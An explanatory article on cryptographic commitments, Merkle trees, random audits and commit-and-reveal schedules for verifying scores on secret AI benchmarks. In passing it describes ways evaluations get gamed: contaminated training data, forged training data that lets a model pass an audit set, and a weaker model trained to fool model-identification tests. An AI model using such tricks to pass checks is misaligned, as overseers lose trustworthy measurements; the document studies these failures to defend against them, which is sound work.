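# Cryptographic commitments and secure computation for checking scores on secret AI tests

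## Why a score on a hidden test is hard to check

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The score is the share of the model's answers that match the key. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. With a hidden benchmark, one organisation keeps the questions and the key to itself and publishes only the result.

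Three parties have a stake in that result. The *evaluator* holds the secret questions and the answer key. The *developer* holds the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The *reader* is someone outside both organisations, such as a regulator, a customer or a journalist, who sees the score but has neither the questions nor the model. Cryptographers and chip makers have built tools that could replace part of the reader's trust with checks, and how much they could replace depends on what the reader is taking on trust.

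### Why evaluators keep tests secret

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and this text ends up including published test questions. Recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four public base models (models that have had only their first, general round of training) on 20 benchmarks. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, although none of them appeared in its input. One programming problem it reproduced included a typo from the original. Counting only complete matches of question and answer, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base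 reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The experimenters then recomputed each model's average with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. A model may well be able to solve a question it has also memorised, so 16.6 points is the most that those questions can have contributed, and the true effect of the leak could be much smaller.

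*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reached a milder conclusion from 47 released models. Exposure to test questions raised their scores fairly evenly, so the ranking seldom changed, and the exceptions were detectable. ERNIE may be one of those exceptions. But inflated scores are still a problem for anyone who relies on the score itself rather than the ranking, such as a regulator asking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

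OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test made up of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description for certain tasks. OpenAI also asked for more privately written tests.

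Hiding a test's questions blocks the easiest way for them to enter training data, but it also stops outsiders from inspecting the test. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) points to conflicts of interest that can then go unseen, for instance when the company that writes a benchmark also sells services to the companies it ranks. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how this can happen without fraud. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Many contributors had not known this, and Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

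### The dilemma of two secrets

To produce a score, someone has to bring the questions and the model together on one computer. If the computer belongs to the developer, the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's API (the channel customers' programs use to reach the model), and the developer can read them. If the computer belongs to the evaluator, the developer has to hand over the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written from the developer's side at Google DeepMind, describes much the same choice, in which either the evaluator risks its questions or the developer risks its intellectual property.

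School exams have a milder version of this problem. As Truong and colleagues note, a human candidate remembers little of an exam paper, whereas a model's interface receives every question in full on every run, and the developer could log the test each time, on purpose or by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to closed models by testing the models through interfaces whose terms allowed the developer to reuse the data.

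The usual remedy is a contract. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on visual puzzles, requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every developer whose model it tests. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), still acknowledges that the 120 "semi-private" tasks sent to commercial interfaces "carry some risk of leakage", and the foundation keeps another 120 fully private for final competition scoring. Such a contract gives the evaluator grounds for complaint if the developer breaks it, but doesn't help anyone detect the breach.

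Giving the evaluator the model's weights is rarely an option for the strongest proprietary models. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had ever received unencrypted frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark, so they tried testing a Gemini model inside protected hardware. The problem disappears when a developer publishes its weights, because the evaluator can download the model and run it on its own computers.

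### One number from 500 questions

Suppose an evaluator holds 500 secret multiple-choice questions with four options each, and a developer holds a secret model. The evaluator announces that the model answered 410 questions correctly, a score of 82%. Blind guessing would get about 125 right, or 25%. A reader with no particular reason to trust either organisation wants to know whether to believe the 82%.

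Rajore and colleagues supply a convenient notation. The questions, or items, are x_1, …, x_t, with t = 500 in the example, and the label l_i is the correct option for item x_i. M stands for the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of operations that it performs, and w for its weights, so that M(w, x_i) is the model's answer to item x_i. The correct-answer bit z_i is 1 if M(w, x_i) = l_i and 0 if it is not. Accuracy is the mean of these bits:

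Acc = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_t) / t

For the example, this gives 410/500 = 0.82. The reader knows t and Acc but cannot recompute any z_i, because only the evaluator has the items and labels and only the developer has w.

### Six claims behind the score

Anyone who believes the 82% believes six separate things, and each of them can be false while the other five are true.

1. **The evaluator fixed the questions and the key before the run.** An evaluator who can still edit the key after seeing the answers can move the score at will. Changing 25 labels to agree with the model's wrong answers lifts 82% to 87%. Honest edits move scores too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the group corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the group reported that rankings stayed similar while scores rose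 across the board. Epoch AI announced the revision and left the first version online. The reader in the example could not detect a revision that the evaluator kept quiet.

2. **The developer fixed the model before it could see the test.** Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, observe that companies auditing a supplier's model typically show the supplier the audit data, with no mechanism to ensure that training has finished first. They demonstrated what a dishonest supplier could do with that. By forging the training data, they produced a model that scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. Accidents happen as well. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed in 2026 that an old snapshot of its own code had slipped into the training data of the model Grok 4.5 and had given that model an advantage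 on Cursor's in-house benchmark. Cursor could not say how large the advantage was.

3. **The model named in the result produced the answers.** An interface returns text, and text is weak evidence of which model wrote it. A provider may quietly substitute a cheaper model, or reroute requests when its machines are busy, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that even the innocent version invalidates benchmarks run through a third party's interface. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches at commercial gateways, along with an experiment in which a weaker model learned to fool the tests meant to identify it. A name can also cover several models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% and 88% on a hidden set, at two levels of computing cost, while a version of o3 that the public could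 use scored 53%. Part of that gap may come from the computing budget, but a reader who took 88% as the score of the product would have been badly wrong. Meta's Llama 4 caused a similar confusion on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The Decoder (2025) quotes the site's complaint that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a customised version.

4. **The evaluator graded the answers by the stated rule against the fixed key.** With four options there is little room for error beyond a bug in the program that reads off the chosen letter. Freer formats leave much more. When OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, 59.4% turned out to have serious faults in the tests or the task description. In one of them the grading program looks for a function by a name that the description never mentions. The stated rule was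 to fix the problem; the rule in force was to fix the problem and guess the name.

5. **Neither side learned the other's secret.** In the example, one run through the developer's interface delivers all 500 questions to the developer. This claim differs from the rest because its failure need not spoil the present score. The 82% may be perfectly sound, and the damage falls on the next model, whose developer has now had months with the questions.

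6. **The published result covers every attempt.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies tested several private variants on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then known, and submitted only the score of the one they preferred.

### Three ways of taking someone's word

So far, evaluators have mostly dealt with these claims by choosing an organisation to trust. Rajore and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by whose computer runs the model.

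The evaluator can query the model through the developer's interface and trust the developer not to keep the questions. This suits proprietary models, and it is how ARC Prize tests them on its semi-private tasks. The foundation runs these tests itself because developers' self-reported scores vary with the data they choose and how they prompt the model. Alternatively, the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, where the developer never sees the questions, but in practice this is limited to models with open weights. Or the developer can send its weights, and the evaluator its questions, to a third party that runs the test and reports the score. Neither side then sees the other's secret, but the third party sees both, so both sides have to trust it.

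The table lists whose word the reader has to take for each claim.

| Claim | Developer runs the model | Evaluator runs the model | Third party runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fixed before the run | Evaluator | Evaluator | Third party, from the time it receives the test |
| Model fixed before the developer could see the test | Developer | Evaluator, from the time it receives the weights | Third party, from the time it receives the weights |
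| Named model gave the answers | Developer | Evaluator, and the developer for sending the right weights | Third party, and the developer for sending the right weights |
| Answers graded by the stated rule | Evaluator | Evaluator | Third party |
| Secrets kept | Developer, which sees the questions | Evaluator, which sees the weights | Third party, which sees both |
| Every attempt reported | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator | Third party |

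Moving the run to another computer changes the names in the cells, but no cell gives the reader anything to check. The developer appears in the last row of the first column because a developer that has logged the questions can rerun them in private as often as it likes.

### The tools that could replace trust

Six pieces of technology come up again and again in proposals to do better.

A *hash*, or digest, is a short, fixed-length string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a different file with that hash is infeasible. The evaluator in the example could hash all 500 questions and their answer key into one line of characters.

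A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret without disclosing it. Rajore and colleagues compare it to a locked box. The recipient cannot see what is inside (cryptographers call this property *hiding*), and the sender cannot change the contents after handing the box over (*binding*). The sender can later release the key, or *opening*, so that anyone can check what the box held.

A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a private key attaches to a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A false statement can have a valid signature, so signing a score shows who vouches for it but not whether it is right.

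A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a computation isolated by hardware designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software the enclave is running, which the evaluator and developer can both inspect before they send in their secrets. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of each other.

*Secure multi-party computation* is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the classic illustration, two millionaires find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. For a benchmark, the evaluator would put in the questions and labels, the developer would put in the weights, and the protocol would output only the accuracy. Rajore and colleagues have built a system, also named TRUCE, that can score models this way.

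A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer in the example could commit to its weights and then prove, without revealing them, that the committed model answers 410 of the 500 questions correctly. In the usual set-up, though, the developer has to see the questions to compute the proof.

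## Committing to a test set and answer key with hashes

The first of the six claims behind the 82%, that the evaluator fixed the questions and key before the run, is the easiest to check. If the evaluator published a hash of them beforehand, files with rewritten labels will no longer match it. Making the hash takes a fraction of a second and needs nothing from the developer. However, nobody else can check the files against the hash until the evaluator releases them, which ends the test's secrecy. Partial solutions include opening a few items and keeping the rest sealed.

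### From files to a published digest

The evaluator in the running example would go through five steps.

1. Put everything that affects the score into one file, F, with an exact byte form. That means the 500 questions, their options in order, the key, the prompt template and the grading program.
2. Draw a *salt*, s, of 32 random bytes and keep it secret.
3. Compute C = SHA-256(s || F), where || means joining two strings end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.
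4. Publish C and have someone outside the organisation record the date.
5. Later, release F and s. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with C.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. A trailing space, a Windows line ending in place of a Unix one, or an accented letter that two programs store differently will produce a completely different digest. From the digest alone, a reader can't tell harmless reformatting from a changed label. The evaluator should therefore archive the exact file it hashed, rather than export the questions from a database again later.

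Some projects specify the format in great detail. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol for showing that a sample of private data was drawn at random. Its specification fixes the encoding down to the width of the integers and includes worked examples so that independently written programs produce exactly the same bytes. The arrangement is more awkward in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), where each file of evaluation rules has its own SHA-256 hash in its header. Writing a hash into a file changes the file's hash, so the calculation has to leave that line out, and anyone checking it needs to know exactly which bytes to skip.

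The salt should have a fixed length. If it could be any length, an evaluator could later claim that the first few bytes of the file were part of the salt, and the digest would still match.

### What the hash guarantees, and what the salt adds

Luck and colleagues write a commitment as com ← Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a random value. In the procedure above, these are the file and the salt. Binding (the evaluator can't change the contents) and hiding (nobody else can see them) depend on different properties of the hash function.

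Binding depends on *collision resistance*, which means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. It isn't enough that nobody can find a second file to match a given file's digest, because a dishonest evaluator can choose both files before publishing anything, which makes a match easier to find. For SHA-256, the best general method of finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

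Shortening the digest removes this margin. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, fixed its data, scoring program and hypotheses in files before each test, but prints only the first 16 hexadecimal digits of each file's hash. Sixteen digits are 64 bits, so an ordinary computer can find two files whose hashes start with the same 16 digits in roughly 2^32 attempts, or about 4 billion. Nothing suggests that anyone did so here, but the printed digits alone give a reader much weaker evidence than the full 64 characters would.

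Hiding needs a stronger assumption than collision resistance. If a function printed the last character of a file next to the file's SHA-256 digest, collisions would be as hard to find as for SHA-256 itself, but the output would reveal that character. Karamuk and colleagues therefore assume separately that SHA-256 behaves like a random function (a "random oracle") and that the salts are secret and unpredictable.

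Without a salt, a hash doesn't hide a short answer. Suppose the evaluator publishes the SHA-256 hash of the one-letter answer to question 1. Anyone can hash all four possible letters and see which digest matches. A ten-question key has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible versions, which a laptop can hash in seconds.

Hashing all 500 answers together may not keep them secret from the developer. There are 4^500 possible answer keys, far too many to try, but once the test has been run through the developer's own interface, the developer has every question and could work out most of the answers. If it is sure of 490 of them, it can hash each of the 1,048,576 combinations of the other ten until one matches the digest. Including the text of the questions in the file doesn't help, because the developer has that too. If the file also includes a secret 32-byte salt, the developer would have to guess the salt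 as well, out of 2^256 possibilities.

An evaluator that loses the salt can never open the commitment, even if it still has the files. Readers can't distinguish this from an evaluator choosing not to open it. NoCherry counts a missing opening as a failure, which seems right, since otherwise an evaluator could avoid opening any commitment by claiming to have lost the salt. Its software derives all the salts in a commitment from one secret value, so the evaluator can back up that value instead of every salt.

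### Dating the digest

A digest on the evaluator's own website doesn't prove when the evaluator made it, because the evaluator can edit the page. Dates in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, don't prove this either, because they come from the clock of whoever saves the change. *How far does a hash-only sender go?* (2026), a study of sending short text messages in very few bits, reports log entries showing that the experimental plan and a hash of the test messages were saved at 13:43:08 and uploaded at 13:43:10, and that the first decoding run followed at 13:43:47. It calls these entries "local records, not an independent timestamp".

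A *timestamping service* is the simplest outside witness. The evaluator sends it the digest, and the service returns a signed statement of the digest and the time. An internet standard for such services has existed since 2001. The service never sees the questions, but it could help the evaluator cheat by signing a false date. Karamuk and colleagues address this by sending the commitment to several independently run servers. The reader decides beforehand which servers' receipts to require, so the evaluator can backdate the commitment only if all of those servers collude.

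*Transparency logs* make the record public. A log operator adds each digest to a list that is only supposed to grow, and regularly signs a short fingerprint of the whole list. Outsiders keep and compare these fingerprints, so an operator that inserted or removed an old entry would risk being caught. Browsers and website-certificate issuers already rely on such logs.

A blockchain can serve the same purpose. OpenTimestamps, which Peter Todd announced in 2016, combines many digests into one and records that digest in the Bitcoin blockchain. Backdating an entry would mean redoing the computing work behind every later block. The dates are accurate only to within perhaps a couple of hours, which is enough for a benchmark fixed weeks before a run.

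All of these show that the file existed by a certain time. To support the score, that time must be before the evaluator saw the model's answers. Whether it is depends on the order in which the parties commit.

### One digest for 500 separate items

If the evaluator publishes a single hash of the whole file, it can't open one question without opening them all. It could instead publish 500 salted hashes, one for each question with its answer, and open them individually. NoCherry works this way, and takes 200 milliseconds to commit to 100,000 items on a laptop. The list of hashes grows by about 67 bytes per item, and Karamuk and colleagues name its size as the main obstacle to larger collections. They plan a version that uses a *Merkle tree*.

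A Merkle tree reduces the whole list to one 32-byte value. The evaluator computes a salted hash of each of the 500 items to form the leaves, then adds 12 dummy leaves to reach 512, which is 2^9. It hashes the leaves in pairs (leaf 1 with leaf 2, leaf 3 with leaf 4, and so on) to get 256 hashes, then pairs those to get 128, then 64. After nine rounds one hash is left, the *root*, and the evaluator publishes only that.

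To open question 137, the evaluator releases the question, its answer, its salt and nine hashes from the tree. The reader computes the leaf for question 137 and hashes it with its neighbour, which is the first of the nine, then hashes the result with the second, and so on up the tree. If the final hash equals the published root, question 137 was in the committed test at that position. The nine hashes take up 9 × 32 = 288 bytes, and a test with a million items would need only 640 bytes.

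Each leaf needs its own salt. Opening question 137 reveals the hash of the neighbouring leaf, and without a separate salt, a developer that already has the neighbouring question could find its answer by hashing it with each of the four possible answers.

For a test this small, the saving is modest. The full list of 500 bare hashes is 16,000 bytes, whereas opening 100 questions one at a time would take 28,800 bytes of neighbouring hashes, or less if the evaluator sends the shared ones only once. The root's short length is more useful, because the evaluator can print the root in a paper or submit it to a timestamping service and still be able to open a single item.

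### Opening a random sample

Opening single items lets a reader learn something about the quality of a test that stays mostly secret. Rajore and colleagues propose an audit that works this way. The evaluator commits to every question and label, the auditor picks some positions at random, and the evaluator opens those commitments for the auditor to examine. The evaluator can't swap in better questions because it committed before it knew which positions the auditor would choose.

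Suppose that 5% of the items are bad, for instance because their labels are wrong. In the running example that is 25 items, the same number it took to move the score from 82% to 87%. Each random opening has a 95% chance of landing on a good item, so the chance that 100 openings all look good is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

This is the figure that Rajore and colleagues give. It treats the draws as independent, as if the auditor might pick the same question twice. An auditor who picks 100 different questions out of 500 does a little better, because each good item drawn leaves a slightly higher share of bad ones behind. There are C(500, 100) possible samples, and C(475, 100) of them avoid all 25 bad items, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance of missing every bad item is therefore

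C(475, 100) / C(500, 100) ≈ 0.003

The calculation shows that a test with 5% bad items would pass with probability 0.006. Rajore and colleagues phrase this as a guarantee that at least 95% of the items are good, except with that probability. But how confident a reader should be after a pass also depends on how likely the test was to be bad before it was checked.

The audit is good at catching widespread faults but can easily miss rare ones. If only five of the 500 labels are wrong, 100 openings miss all five about a third of the time. Five labels can shift the score by one percentage point, which is sometimes the whole gap between two models. The audit also uses up a fifth of the test, because the evaluator has to treat those 100 questions as exposed unless the auditor can be trusted to keep them secret. The auditor must also be able to recognise a bad item, which could take an expert days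 for very hard mathematics problems.

Checking a random sample leaves gaps even when the arithmetic is right. Karamuk and colleagues point out that the auditor supplies the randomness, so nobody else can tell whether a friendly auditor asked for questions that the evaluator had suggested. In NoCherry, neither of them chooses the questions, because the selection depends on a public random value that appears only after the commitment. Sampling also can't reveal what the evaluator left out. An evaluator could discard every question on which a favoured model does badly before committing, and the remaining questions would still pass the check.

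Rajore and colleagues point out that the evaluator could show the auditor a good test and then run the model on a different one. Closing this last gap requires a single public commitment that covers both the audit and the run, and proof that the run used the committed questions. An enclave can check this directly if the evaluator gives it the opening. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a zero-knowledge proof.

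### Several commitments, one opening

Binding applies to each commitment separately, so it doesn't stop an evaluator from making many of them. The evaluator could commit to an easy version of the test and a hard one, then open whichever suits it once the scores are in. Covering every possible answer key for just 25 four-option questions would take 4^25 commitments, about 10^15, but committing to two or three versions takes almost no effort.

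Random audits are more vulnerable to manipulation. In NoCherry, the sample depends on both the public random value and the commitment, so committing to the same 500 items with fresh salts produces a different sample. An evaluator can register many commitments, wait for the random value, and show the auditor only one whose sample misses the bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor opens a tenth of the items, the evaluator escapes detection with probability 0.35 using one commitment and 0.88 if it can secretly choose among five.

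For the running example, with 25 bad items and 100 openings, the same formula gives an escape rate of about 28% for a hundred hidden attempts and 96% for a thousand. A thousand attempts would take a few minutes of computing at 200 milliseconds or less per commitment, so readers can rely on the 0.003 figure only if they know how many commitments there were.

NoCherry addresses this by giving each commitment a name that the reader agrees to in advance. Each server registers only one commitment under a given name. The reader later checks directly with the servers what they registered, so the evaluator can't secretly discard an unfavourable draw. This fails if the evaluator can use a new identity, and anyone can create new signing keys, so someone has to tie each key to a known organisation. That is probably not hard for a benchmark with a well-known owner, because the owner can announce its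 signing key once and say that it will make one commitment per version of the test.

### Hashed answers that anyone can grade

The *Hashmarks* proposal instead uses hashes to test models for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, where an answer key would itself be a hazard. Experts write and publish the questions, but publish only a hash of each answer. A developer runs its model on the questions, hashes the model's answers in the same way and counts the matches. This lets the developer score its model without receiving the key or giving the evaluator access to the model.

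The experts also answer each other's questions where they can, and the organiser keeps only the questions on which enough of the hashed answers agree. This lets the organiser discard disputed questions without seeing any answers in plain text.

The weakness is that anyone who can grade an answer can also test guesses. A secret salt would prevent both guessing and grading, so Hashmarks uses the text of the question as a public salt. An attacker then can't hash a dictionary once and look up every answer in it, but has to hash it again for each question. The salt doesn't protect short answers, because an attacker can still try every possibility, which takes at most four guesses for a four-option question and two for a yes-or-no question.

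*Slow hashing* makes each guess take more time and memory. Algorithms such as argon2id, which websites use to protect stored passwords, let the organiser set how much. Suppose one hash takes a minute on one processor core. Grading 500 answers then takes a little over eight hours. An attacker with a list of 10,000 common chemicals needs about a week to try them all against one question, or ten minutes with a thousand cores. The attacker can also use a language model to put the most likely candidates first. Slow hashing is therefore a real obstacle when the answer is obscure and the attacker has little computing power, but it gives almost no protection for multiple-choice questions.

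Hashing ten multiple-choice answers together would make them harder to guess, since trying a million combinations at a minute each would take two years on one core. But the grader would learn only whether all ten answers were right, so a model that got nine right would score the same as one that got none right.

Hashmarks is also limited by its need for exact matches. "Aspirin", "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" have unrelated hashes, so the organiser has to choose questions with one accepted answer and specify exactly how to write it. Hashmarks can't be used to grade essays, proofs or computer programs, or to give partial credit. Outsiders also can't check whether a developer has reported its own result honestly, which would require a proof of the model's performance.

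*CapBencher* describes a different way to publish a benchmark without giving away the full key. The organiser rewrites each question so that several answers are logically correct, picks one of them at random and publishes it as the solution. If each question has two correct answers, even a perfect model should match the published one only about half the time. A model that scores well above that ceiling has almost certainly been exposed to the key. This method makes leaks detectable but doesn't prevent them, and it involves no hash that could be cracked.

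### Why an encrypted file may not be a commitment

Some evaluators publish an encrypted answer file and release the key later. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research-level mathematics questions, posted encrypted answers on a website, and said they would release the answers on 13 February 2026, about a week later. Encryption is more practical than hashing in one respect, because anyone can keep a copy of the encrypted file and the evaluator needs to preserve only a short key. But a leaked key exposes the whole text, whereas a leaked salt exposes nothing to someone who doesn't already have the text or a good guess at it.

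With several common encryption methods, the same encrypted file can open to different texts under different keys. Albertini, Duong and colleagues (2022), in *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment*, built a tool that produces such files, in which each of two keys opens a different valid document. The tool works with AES-GCM, one of the most widely used encryption methods, and with formats that include PDF and Windows programs.

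AES-GCM detects tampering in order to protect two people who share a key against an outsider who doesn't have it. Its designers did not try to stop an evaluator from cheating by choosing both keys itself. Bellare and Hoang, in *Efficient Schemes for Committing Authenticated Encryption*, define the missing property as a game that an attacker wins by finding two inputs with different keys that encrypt to the same file. Known attacks win this game against AES-GCM, ChaCha20/Poly1305 and several other popular methods.

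To cheat this way, the evaluator has to write both texts before it publishes the file. It also needs a motive, and First Proof offered little, because its answers were mathematical proofs that experts could check themselves. An evaluator would be more tempted to prepare two versions of an answer key.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam-style event in which organisers seal the tasks, freeze the submitted models, run everything through one program and then release it all. To guard against later changes, the organisers would publish a hash of an encrypted archive of the tasks. The hash fixes the encrypted bytes, but with AES-GCM those bytes could still decrypt to different contents under two different keys. The organisers can easily prevent this by also publishing a salted hash of the unencrypted archive or a commitment to the key. They could instead use encryption that commits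 to its key, such as Bellare and Hoang's modified form of GCM, which doesn't make the file any longer.

### Benchmarks that have published hashes

Published examples of secret benchmarks with a digest are hard to find, even though producing one takes little effort. The clearest is *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), which tests the calculations that hospital physicists do when they plan radiation treatment. A program generates its 1,200 secret items from a 32-byte secret key. Nusrat publishes a SHA-256 hash covering the identifiers and numerical parameters of all the items, along with hashes of the software packages that determine the wording and the grading program. The secret key serves as a salt, because a guesser would have to get the parameters of all 1,200 items right at once. If the test leaks, a new key can be used to generate a new test.

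The digest appears in the same paper as the first scores, so a reader would need separate evidence that it existed before those runs. The paper's publication date is enough evidence for any model tested later.

*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) publishes one hash for its test inputs and another for the reference labels, while the clinical text stays restricted. The records for the two systems it compares include the same two hashes, which supports the claim that both were given the same test. Using the same test matters as much to a comparison as fixing the test in advance.

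Teams more commonly use hashes to freeze files that they intend to make public anyway. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, did this for a benchmark of 1,200 questions, including some where the right response is "I don't know" because no answer can be supported. Before scoring any model on the test questions, they hashed the data files, the prompts, the model settings, the program that runs the models, the grader and the code that adds up the results. They then accepted a model's output only if the hash of its dataset matched the frozen one and its list of questions was complete. Because the data are public, the hashes don't keep anything secret, but they help the team, and later anyone who downloads the files, check that all 18 runs used the same test.

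Know2Guess also shows why a commitment should cover more than questions and answers. Changing only the wording of the prompt raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.28 to 0.44. A more lenient program for reading the answers raised FLAN-T5-Large's score from 0.08 to 0.13 on the same output. An evaluator that had committed only to the questions and key could have chosen among these scores afterwards, and every hash would still have matched.

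### Correcting a frozen test

Committing to a test set and answer key also locks in any mistakes they contain. Epoch AI's revision of 42% of FrontierMath suggests that even a serious test will usually have mistakes. Correcting one changes the digest, so the evaluator needs a way to make corrections that don't look like tampering.

Nusrat ran into this problem soon after the test runs. He read the official radiation-shielding report that some of the items were based on and found two points where the items misstated the report or left something open. Of the nine answers from the four best models that the grader marked wrong, four had followed the report. Nusrat kept the frozen grading, published the effect of the two faults and corrected them in the next version. The reported scores are therefore slightly unfair to the models, but readers can see by how much.

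Cruz and Aji would instead correct the score itself. Under their rules, organisers who find a scoring bug during the event disclose it, fix the program and rerun every submission. That gives better scores, but readers have to trust that the fix was honest, so the organisers would need to keep the old digest public, commit to the new version and release the difference between the two versions. *Don't Pick a Winner* provides a record of this kind. After finding a flaw in its measurements on earlier tests, the team amended the plan for its third test, gave the amendment its own hash and date, and stated that nobody had yet looked at that test's answers or scores.

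## Commit-and-reveal schedules

A commit-and-reveal schedule sets the order of events in advance. Each party commits before it learns anything that would help it cheat, and opens its commitments only when nobody can use the contents to change the result. The order matters because an evaluator's dated commitment proves little if the evaluator had already seen the model's answers, or if the developer could still retrain the model.

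### Seven steps in order

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has written a bank of 5,000 secret questions and wants to test the model on 500 of them. A full schedule would go like this.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, covering its weights and the settings it will run with.
2. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the question bank, the answer key, the scoring rule and a secret random value. It also names a future output of a *randomness beacon*, a public source of random values that nobody can predict before they appear.
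3. The beacon publishes that value. Together with the evaluator's secret, it determines which 500 questions the model will face.
4. The model answers them.
5. The evaluator publishes the score and the transcript of the run, or only a hash of the transcript if the answers would give the questions away.
6. The evaluator reveals the questions, the key and its secret value.
7. Anyone can now repeat the draw, mark the answers and compare everything with the commitments.

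The table shows what goes wrong when two neighbouring steps change places.

| Swap | Who can cheat | How |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator commits to the test before the developer commits to the model | Developer | It can still train on any question that leaks |
| Beacon value appears before the evaluator commits | Evaluator | It can try secrets until one draws convenient questions |
| Run takes place before the beacon value appears | Evaluator | It has to pick the questions itself, and can pick easy ones |
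| Evaluator announces a score before the run ends | Evaluator | It can announce a good partial result and stop there |
| Evaluator reveals the key before anyone has fixed the transcript | Whoever keeps the transcript | They can replace wrong answers with right ones |
| Readers accept the score before the reveal | Evaluator | It may never reveal anything |

Both orders of the first two steps carry risk. If the developer commits first, an evaluator with access to the frozen model can test candidate questions on it and choose ones that raise or lower its score. The evaluator could instead commit to the question bank before the developer commits and add its secret value later, but then questions could leak while the developer is still training. A large bank makes a small leak less useful, and a program that generates fresh questions on demand makes it even less useful.

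An evaluator that chooses its secret after the beacon value is public can inflate the model's score. Say the model gets 82% of the whole bank right, and the evaluator knows from a private run which questions the model gets wrong. The model's score on a random draw of 500 questions will vary around 82% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. By trying a thousand secrets and keeping the best draw, the evaluator can typically get a score of about 87%. Checking the questions and hashes wouldn't reveal this, because every question in the draw is genuine and every hash matches.

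The same reasoning applies to graders. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had language models mark other models' answers, first without and then with the model's name. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored GPT OSS 120B's answers to political questions 1.56 points higher when it had the name, although this result comes from nine questions and is one of many pairings they tested. Under their protocol, the judge publishes a salted hash of its score before the candidate model reveals its identity. The hash shows that the judge didn't change its score after the reveal, but the judge could still have had the name earlier, because an operator that runs both the judge and the candidate could pass it across in private.

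### Questions that do not exist until the beacon value appears

In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) carried out most of this schedule with live models. They study "skills", folders of instructions that an AI agent reads when a task calls for them. A registry wants to list only the skills that help, so it sets an exam in which the agent attempts each task with and without the skill. The skill's author has the developer's role, and the examiner, whom they call the proctor, has the evaluator's.

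The registry first logs a hash of the skill. The proctor then draws a secret and a salt and logs the commitment

c = H(secret || salt || parameters)

where H is a hash function. The parameters include the statistical test, the rule for stopping the exam, the maximum number of tasks, the version of the program that generates the tasks, and which future beacon value the exam will use. Once that value appears, the proctor computes

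exam seed = H(secret || beacon value)

The generator uses the seed and a number i to produce the i-th task and a way to grade it automatically. Chettupalli and Dingari used the beacon drand, a network of servers that jointly publishes a new random value every few seconds.

The seed includes the secret to keep the tasks hidden. If the seed depended only on the beacon value, anyone with the generator could work out the whole exam as soon as the value appeared. The seed also includes the beacon value because a proctor who controlled the whole seed could try many secrets and commit to the one that gave the most convenient tasks. The radiation-treatment benchmark MedPhysBench generates its items from a secret key without a beacon value, so its readers have to trust that Nusrat didn't choose the key this way.

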